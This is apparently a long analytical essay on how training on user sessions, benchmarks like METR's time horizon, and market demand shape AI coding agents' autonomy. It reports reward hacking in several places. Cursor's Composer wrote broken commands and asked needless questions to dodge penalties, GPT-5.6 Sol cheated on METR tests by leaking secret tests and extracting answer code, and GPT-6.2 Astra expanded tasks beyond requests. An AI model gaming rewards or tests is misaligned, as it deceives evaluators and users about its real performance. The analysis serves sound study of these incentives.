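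1. The product logs a session, including the request, the agent's commands and edits, and what the user did afterwards.
2. Software infers an outcome from the user's behavior. Code that stays in the project counts in the agent's favor, and a complaint counts against it.
3. The company filters the records, for example to remove personal details and sessions it has no permission to use.
4. Training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely.
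5. The company tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it is no worse than the old one.
6. If people like the new version, they use it more, which produces more records.

Developers otherwise train coding agents mainly in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, explains that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Records from real users avoid both problems.

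### Fewer suggestions from Cursor Tab

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

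0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behavior, so it needs data from the version it is about to update. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users, collects their reactions, and trains again. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

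The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected suggestions fell. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Tab is a tool system, because a suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it. But how often it makes suggestions depends heavily on the rewards and penalties that engineers choose. With a reward of 0.95 for acceptance and a penalty of 0.05 for rejection, the same method would produce a model that makes a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds 5%.

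### Composer's clarifying questions

Composer, Cursor's model for agents, can read files, run commands and edit code. In each round of training, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user sessions into reward signals, updates the weights, and tests whether the model has become worse. Cursor can release a new checkpoint about every five hours to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

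Cursor reported these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two metrics are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error. Edits that stay in the code are also only a proxy for edits that work, since an edit may stay because nobody has looked at it again. None of the three metrics measures how much Composer did without asking.

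These results also don't show that better checkpoints attract more users, which the flywheel requires. With Auto, Cursor decides how much use Composer gets. Price may also affect usage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that the later Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

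Training on user sessions also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer wrote a tool command incorrectly. Composer learned to write broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

Composer then learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a lower score for bad code by asking a question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

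Cursor hasn't published the formula, but a simpler one with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns zero. For a request with a 40% chance of success, editing earns an average of −0.2 points, so asking scores higher. If the engineers subtract 0.3 points for each question, editing scores higher. The model will now edit whenever its chance of success is above 35%, instead of 50%.

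Composer's training discouraged acting because the reward did not score questions at all. Ratings of single replies seem to have the opposite effect, because a question looks incomplete to the person rating it. Whether training on human reactions favors initiative therefore depends on how the reward treats questions, and commercial training does not always push toward autonomy.

The case also suggests that developers do make some decisions about how autonomous an agent becomes. Nobody at Cursor asked for the decline in editing, but engineers who were tracking the rate judged the decline to be a problem and corrected it. Their decision covered only one behavior, though, and was not a review of everything that Composer does without supervision.

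Companies may also correct some kinds of drift more reliably than others. A coding agent that stops editing code fails at the job customers pay for, so somebody will notice. An agent that edits slightly more than the user requested might draw no complaints, and its extra edits might even stay in the code. If companies usually fix the first problem and miss the second, autonomy could rise even though training pushes in both directions. Cursor says it wants to avoid over-eager editing, so it may well catch both, but one company's account of two reward hacks isn't enough to show whether companies usually do.

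Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because users are trying to get work done and will object. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In the case of the questions, the reward did not, and the researchers credit monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the problem.

### Whose sessions companies can use

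Other companies reserve the right to train on agent sessions but disclose less about how they do it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. This is the default for personal workspaces on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can opt out, but if they later rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Opting out in ChatGPT also doesn't change Codex's separate controls for training on a user's full environment.

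Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. Now it may use the data unless the user opts out (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented this as a choice, which existing users had to make by October 8, 2025 to continue using Claude. The policy covers chats and Claude Code sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. It said it wanted the data partly because a developer who debugs code with a model provides "valuable signals" for future models (quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*).

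Neither company trains on the sessions of business customers by default. Commercial users of Claude Code can also set it up so that Anthropic keeps no transcripts on its servers, according to Anthropic's *Data policies*. These exclusions could affect what models learn, because a hobbyist's sessions are more likely to enter the training data than a bank's, and a hobbyist may not mind an agent reorganizing a whole project when a bank might strongly object.

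The policies establish what OpenAI and Anthropic may do, but don't disclose which sessions the companies select, how they decide whether a session went well, or how much the sessions contribute to training. It also matters how the companies treat requests for approval. If a user approves 99 out of 100 requests, a company could conclude that the agent was right to ask, or that 99 of the requests were unnecessary. Training based on the second conclusion would teach the agent to ask less often.

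### Laboratories as their own users

AI laboratories also use agents to develop their next models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, at which a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work but the AI can do most of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, the AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

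According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by compiling about 15,000 tasks from Slack messages and other internal records from July 2026. It grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

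Claude therefore helped to grade its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. The choice of July tasks could also exaggerate the rise, since some kinds of work may have become common only after agents could do them. These problems alone probably don't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

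METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, but warned that it might not extend to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

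Anthropic has plenty of records of its own agents' work, though nothing above shows that it trains Claude on them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Anthropic could use the blocked actions as negative examples, as Cursor did with broken commands, although this might also teach agents to get past the monitor.

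Internal use could steer training even without these records, because the people who choose what to improve are also users. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Staff facing this bottleneck have a reason to prefer a checkpoint whose work needs less review. If they chose a checkpoint for that reason, Anthropic would be selecting for autonomy as a customer of its own product, deliberately in at least that case and with a much shorter delay than in the outside market.

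### When tasks take hours

In early 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work increasingly in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Feedback per hour of work will almost certainly become scarcer. An agent that gets a reaction every ten minutes receives 48 in an eight-hour day, while one that reports every four hours receives two. Each reaction then covers hundreds of actions, and developers have to work out during training which of them mattered. More users and more agents running at once could make up for the drop in reactions per agent.

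Longer tasks also conflict with Cursor's fast releases. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five hours, the version that started the task will be outdated before the user reacts to the result. Cursor would have to release less often or train on data from older versions, which it says makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior too far.

The feedback will not necessarily be clearer. A user can easily see whether a program runs but may not read all the changes the agent made. Training on a good result could then reward every step the agent took, including steps the user would have refused to approve. A user who complains about the result might also say nothing about the step that caused the problem.

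Asking a question also delays the work more when the user is away for long periods. Suppose a task takes four hours, the user returns every four hours, and the request is ambiguous. An agent that asks just after the user leaves waits four hours for an answer and finishes after eight. One that guesses finishes after four hours if it is right, and after eight if it has to start again. A reward for finishing quickly would then favor guessing even if most guesses were wrong, as long as a wrong guess did no harm beyond the lost time. If the user is present and answers within a minute, asking takes four hours and one minute, so guessing is faster on average only if it is right more than 99.5% of the time. An agent can avoid the long wait by asking before the user leaves, but only about problems it can foresee.

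## Benchmarks and task-length measures as targets

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that software usually scores as soon as the agent finishes, so a developer doesn't have to wait hours for a user's reaction. Benchmarks influence which systems are selected if a laboratory trains on similar tasks, chooses between checkpoints by their scores, or plans its next model around the scores it wants to announce.

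### From published test to selector

AI developers use benchmark results to announce new models. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra showed scores on nine tests, including Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science and Automation Bench (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon included a chart of how often its AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

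Benchmarks are linked to training partly because a program that scores a benchmark task can also supply a reward signal with little change. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, which is why it has driven gains in coding and math, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Developers have cited scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, when announcing models, and have used tasks in the same format for training. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. Each task gives a model the code of a real project and a report of a bug or missing feature. The model writes a change, and software checks it by running the tests that came with the programmers' own fix. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified,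 a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had screened, and by November 2025 Anthropic was announcing a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the task sets differ. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek wrote in its DeepSeek-V3.2 report that it had built training environments from pairs of bug reports and fixes on GitHub, the same format as SWE-bench.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model with a high score could therefore gain the last few points by remembering or guessing the expected solution, and a laboratory that chose checkpoints by those points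 would have been selecting partly for memory.

### The best of many variants

Outsiders seldom see labs choose models by score, because labs rarely publish the versions they reject. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, is an exception. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

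Publishing only the best of several scores raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1,300 points and the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten measured scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a company that publishes only that score will announce about 1,315. With 20 variants, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing 20 variants added about 50 points, enough for a weaker family of models to outrank a stronger one that had submitted a single version.

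Choosing among equal variants raises the published score without changing the model. The choice can affect autonomy only if the variants differ. Suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten will then score about 22 points above the mean, with half of that lead due to true quality and the rest to luck. If autonomy has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, the chosen variant will be, on average, about 0.65 standard deviations above the mean in autonomy, even though nobody considered autonomy when choosing it.

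Chatbot Arena mostly compares conversational replies, so the correlation between a model's score there and how often it acts without asking may well be close to zero. The correlation should be higher on agent tests, where a model gets points for finishing a job alone. But no laboratory is known to have published the scores of its rejected agent checkpoints along with any measure of how often they acted without asking.

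### METR's time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, METR pays specialists to do most of its tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. Each model then attempts each task about six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

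A logistic curve then relates success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows a fit to invented results, with 30 attempts at each task length.

| Human time | Successes | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
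|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 16 | 53% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 1 hour and k = 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, the length at which the odds of success are four to one.

Now suppose the model found the answer key in 12 further attempts at the four-hour tasks, and the evaluators count these as successes. The 50% horizon rises to about 2 hours and 8 minutes. The 80% horizon falls to about 6 minutes because the new curve is flatter, even though the model has only gained successes. A few results on the longest tasks can change both figures substantially.

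Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. Reliability matters for autonomy because an owner who has to check every result gains less from leaving the agent alone. But an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at a given task length may still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who learned which tasks the agent always completed could leave it alone with those.

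### Readings at the edge of the scale

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the first ChatGPT could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that took about 12 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

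METR increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours in its test set from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved almost all of its tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that the set held about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

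Test results can depend heavily on scoring, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

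| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the longest of the three figures is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of them robust. For selection, the spread between the figures matters more than which one is right. METR's reviewers search for cheating and score it as failure, so a model gains nothing from cheating unless they miss it. A laboratory that ranked its checkpoints by tests passed, without such a review, would favor the ones that cheat most effectively.

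METR's new measurements, published on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

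### What agentic tests reward

A test can favor finished work without favoring initiative, depending on what the scoring software checks. In OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer, a script inspects the relevant files and settings after the agent finishes an assignment. Terminal-Bench has the agent work by typing commands, then runs tests on what it produced. Both mostly judge the final state, so an agent that is asked to repair a program and also deletes an old folder gets full marks unless a test needs that folder.

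METR's tasks are similar in this respect. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of how the tasks differ from real work. Software scores all of them, which leaves less room for value judgments. None involves other autonomous agents, and METR calls most of them "unpunishing" because a single mistake rarely ruins the result. An agent can try something risky, see it fail and try again, whereas at work the same attempt might delete a customer's data.

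METR writes its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, so an agent shouldn't need to ask questions, and a capable agent that never asks loses no points. Such tasks also give little direct reward for guessing. The reward grows when tasks omit necessary details and nobody is available to supply them. If 10 of 100 tasks omit such a detail, an agent that stops to ask fails all ten, while one that guesses correctly half the time passes five. Making benchmarks more like real work by leaving out details could therefore increase the selection for guessing, unless the benchmarks include a simulated user who answers questions.

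Most of these tests thus do little to discourage unrequested actions, apart from cheating that the evaluators detect, and nothing to encourage asking. Initiative could therefore rise as a correlated trait, but this doesn't show that it has. The closest thing to a report of such a rise is Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes a model that solves extremely hard problems, is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, and often expands an assignment beyond what the user wanted. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Sam Altman acknowledged at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's account is an informal collection of opinions and doesn't compare how often this model and earlier ones exceeded a request.

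### Steering or a common cause

The time horizon may have risen because laboratories aimed at it, or because models became better at almost everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows a rough check. According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. At those rates, the horizon should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months. METR's measurements give about the same speed, so the horizon has not clearly grown faster than general capability would predict.

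This favors a common cause, but it isn't an independent test, because the five-point rule comes from the same models and laboratories also aim at many of the benchmarks in the index. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of tasks, including operating a computer and driving a car, though at very different absolute levels. Training narrowly for METR's software tasks would not have produced the progress in driving. Laboratories might, however, have produced the progress in computer use by training for its own prominent benchmarks.

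Records of real work, which no public leaderboard scores, also show progress. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Success varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs but only 29% when they built environments for training and testing models.

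Time horizons are much shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap is unrelated to targeting benchmarks, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code may do the same job much faster. The rest could arise because training has favored clean, checkable tasks, or because messy tasks are harder.

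General capability probably explains most of the rise in the time horizon, while the ease of automatic checking affects which skills improve fastest. Neither shows whether models have become more inclined to act without permission, since a model that can work alone for a week may still ask before each purchase. To separate capability from inclination, a laboratory could compare checkpoints with equal general ability but different amounts of training on agentic tasks, and measure how often they do more than they were asked. If the checkpoints with more agentic training did so more often, general capability could not explain the difference.

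### A measure built to warn

METR created the time horizon to measure AI capabilities, not to give laboratories a goal. It was founded to give the public and policymakers credible information about the pace of progress, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR (2025) says its capabilities work aims to predict capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, and that the results feed into risk management by companies and governments. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes as part of its case that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. A much longer horizon would have been a reason for more caution.

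METR's test is also awkward to use for selecting models during training, because METR keeps some of its tasks private and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the published horizon came too late to influence OpenAI's choice of checkpoint. A laboratory that wanted to select by task length would have to build its own version of the test.

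The time horizon can still influence what companies try to build next. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores" and that investors study the chart for signs of a slowdown. The article doesn't cite an internal plan that sets a horizon as a target, so it is better evidence that companies compete over the number than that the number affects training. A long horizon helps a company sell a model but makes it harder to argue that the model is safe to release.

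## What sales and adoption show about demand for autonomy

Companies that sell AI agents reported fast growth in 2026. Their customers may have been paying for autonomy itself, or for better results that autonomous products happen to deliver. If customers want only the results, a product that asks for approval more often can still win them over by doing better work, but it will struggle if they are paying not to be interrupted.

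### Separating autonomy from results

The cleanest test of demand for autonomy would be to sell one model at one price in three versions and assign customers to them at random. One version would only give advice, one would act after approval, and one would work unattended. The renewal rates below are invented.

| Version | Renewals if customers want finished work | Renewals if customers want to be left alone |
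|---|---|---|
| Only advises | 60% | 60% |
| Acts after approval | 75% | 62% |
| Works unattended | 76% | 76% |

The unattended version does best in both columns, so a company couldn't tell which kind of demand it had from its best seller alone. It would also need the middle version's results. And it would have to measure the quality of the work, because an unattended agent might finish more tasks in a month or make more mistakes. No company seems to have published such a test, and RAND took adoption as given when it compared economies with agents to economies with tools.

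Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives indirect evidence of demand for autonomy, because users can either approve actions or let the agent run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Both settings are in the same product, so the increase suggests that people want more autonomy once they have seen the agent do well. But people who were disappointed probably left long before their 750th session, so part of the increase may only reflect who stayed.

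Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

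### Users and revenue

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI said that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a tool for research and documents, together had more than 35 million weekly users, compared with about 5 million for Codex alone in June, Business Standard reported. These figures don't give a growth rate for either product. The September total is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Anthropic discloses revenue instead of user numbers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), its quarterly revenue in 2026 rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 45%. Demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation, or a shortage of computing power may have limited sales.

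Existing customers accounted for much of the growth. Those who had been paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September, according to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Customers who had only tried an agent out of curiosity would not have increased their spending that much, although the figure excludes individual subscribers.

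Usage-based charges made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Under this pricing, an agent that works for an hour brings in more than a chatbot that answers one question. On the Claude Enterprise plan, people who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much. The typical difference must be smaller, because this compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average person who didn't use it.

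Usage-based pricing also makes revenue a poor measure of customer satisfaction. If an agent makes a mistake and starts again, the customer pays for both attempts. A product team that ranked versions of its agent by revenue would favor the ones that run longest, at least until customers moved to a cheaper rival.

Coding agents' share of Anthropic's revenue is uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue (current income projected over a year) at $2.5 billion. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* gives $14 billion for the whole company in February, when Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion, so Claude Code's share was about 18%. The same page repeats later estimates of 50% to 60% but doesn't say who made them, so they deserve little weight. Claude Code's revenue also excludes what other companies pay to run their own coding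 agents on Anthropic's models.

Agent use is concentrated in software. In Anthropic's study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through its public interface for developers, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Programmers can easily check an agent's work by running tests, and they can undo its changes. Their willingness to leave an agent alone may therefore be a poor guide to what a hospital or a law firm would accept. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, found the customer stories in the prospectus impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak elsewhere, even though Anthropic had presumably picked its best examples.

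Some evidence suggests that use of AI agents is spreading. Anthropic says people adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than they adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But Anthropic had far more customers when it released Cowork in January 2026 than when it released Claude Code in February 2025.

A few buyers also have a large influence on this market. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, eMarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. An AI company could therefore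 build for a few large businesses with many programmers if it follows revenue, or for people with very different needs if it follows user count.

### Muse and dots

Meta's Muse, released on September 8, 2026, can book, buy and negotiate for its user, as described in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). It plans a task by itself and starts once the user authorizes it. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval, according to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026).

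Muse started slowly, with about 83,000 iPhone downloads in the United States by September 11, according to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026). The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* reports a total of 902,000 downloads in the first six days, based on data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Meta's earlier and much less autonomous app, Meta AI, had 773,000 in the same period after its release. Muse's 17% lead allows a rough comparison of one company's products with and without autonomous operation. But Muse also drew on users' Instagram and Facebook content and arrived more than a year later, when more people knew about AI assistants. People could also use it inside WhatsApp without downloading anything.

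Investors reacted more strongly than this comparison suggests. Meta's shares rose 11% on September 21. Three days later, JPMorgan raised its price target for the stock from $820 to $920 because of Muse, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026).

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, a day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends noted that the new agents even borrowed Muse's bubbly, cartoonish look. That look is much easier to change in a few weeks than the underlying system.

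A few weeks after Muse's release, more than 3 million people prompted it at least once a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Roughly a million people therefore counted as users without prompting it that week. Chatbots have few such users, so weekly totals for chatbots and always-on agents aren't directly comparable.

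On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Muse had gained over 10 million users in the United States and Canada. About a quarter of them used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cited Sensor Tower data showing that 23% of Muse users were still active after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT and Claude. That is a good result for a new app, although most people who tried Muse had not stayed active.

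Shopping was the most common use of Muse, and more than a quarter of users had shopped with it. By November 20, OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make purchases (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Meta again, but it had been working on shopping agents since Operator, so it may have planned the feature earlier.

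On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan and to Europe. It said that a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but would still check before important actions (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that the same update let users see current tasks and stop them. OpenAI thus removed some requests for approval and made it easier to intervene, much as experienced Claude Code users had done for themselves. It didn't disclose whether users had complained about the requests.

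### Buyers who hold back

Broader surveys show slower adoption and little sign of higher profits. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were scaling agents, and only 39% reported any effect of AI on operating profit. Profits may take longer to appear, but if agents aren't raising them, companies are buying agents for the results they expect.

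In the Census Bureau's business survey, only a minority of US companies report using AI of any kind, so the share using agents is presumably lower.

Some buyers objected to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The consultant didn't name the client, and the amount is large enough to raise doubt. Still, usage-based pricing gives buyers a reason to limit even agents whose work they trust, because an unsupervised agent can run up an unexpected bill. Anthropic's total revenue grew in the following quarter despite any such limits.

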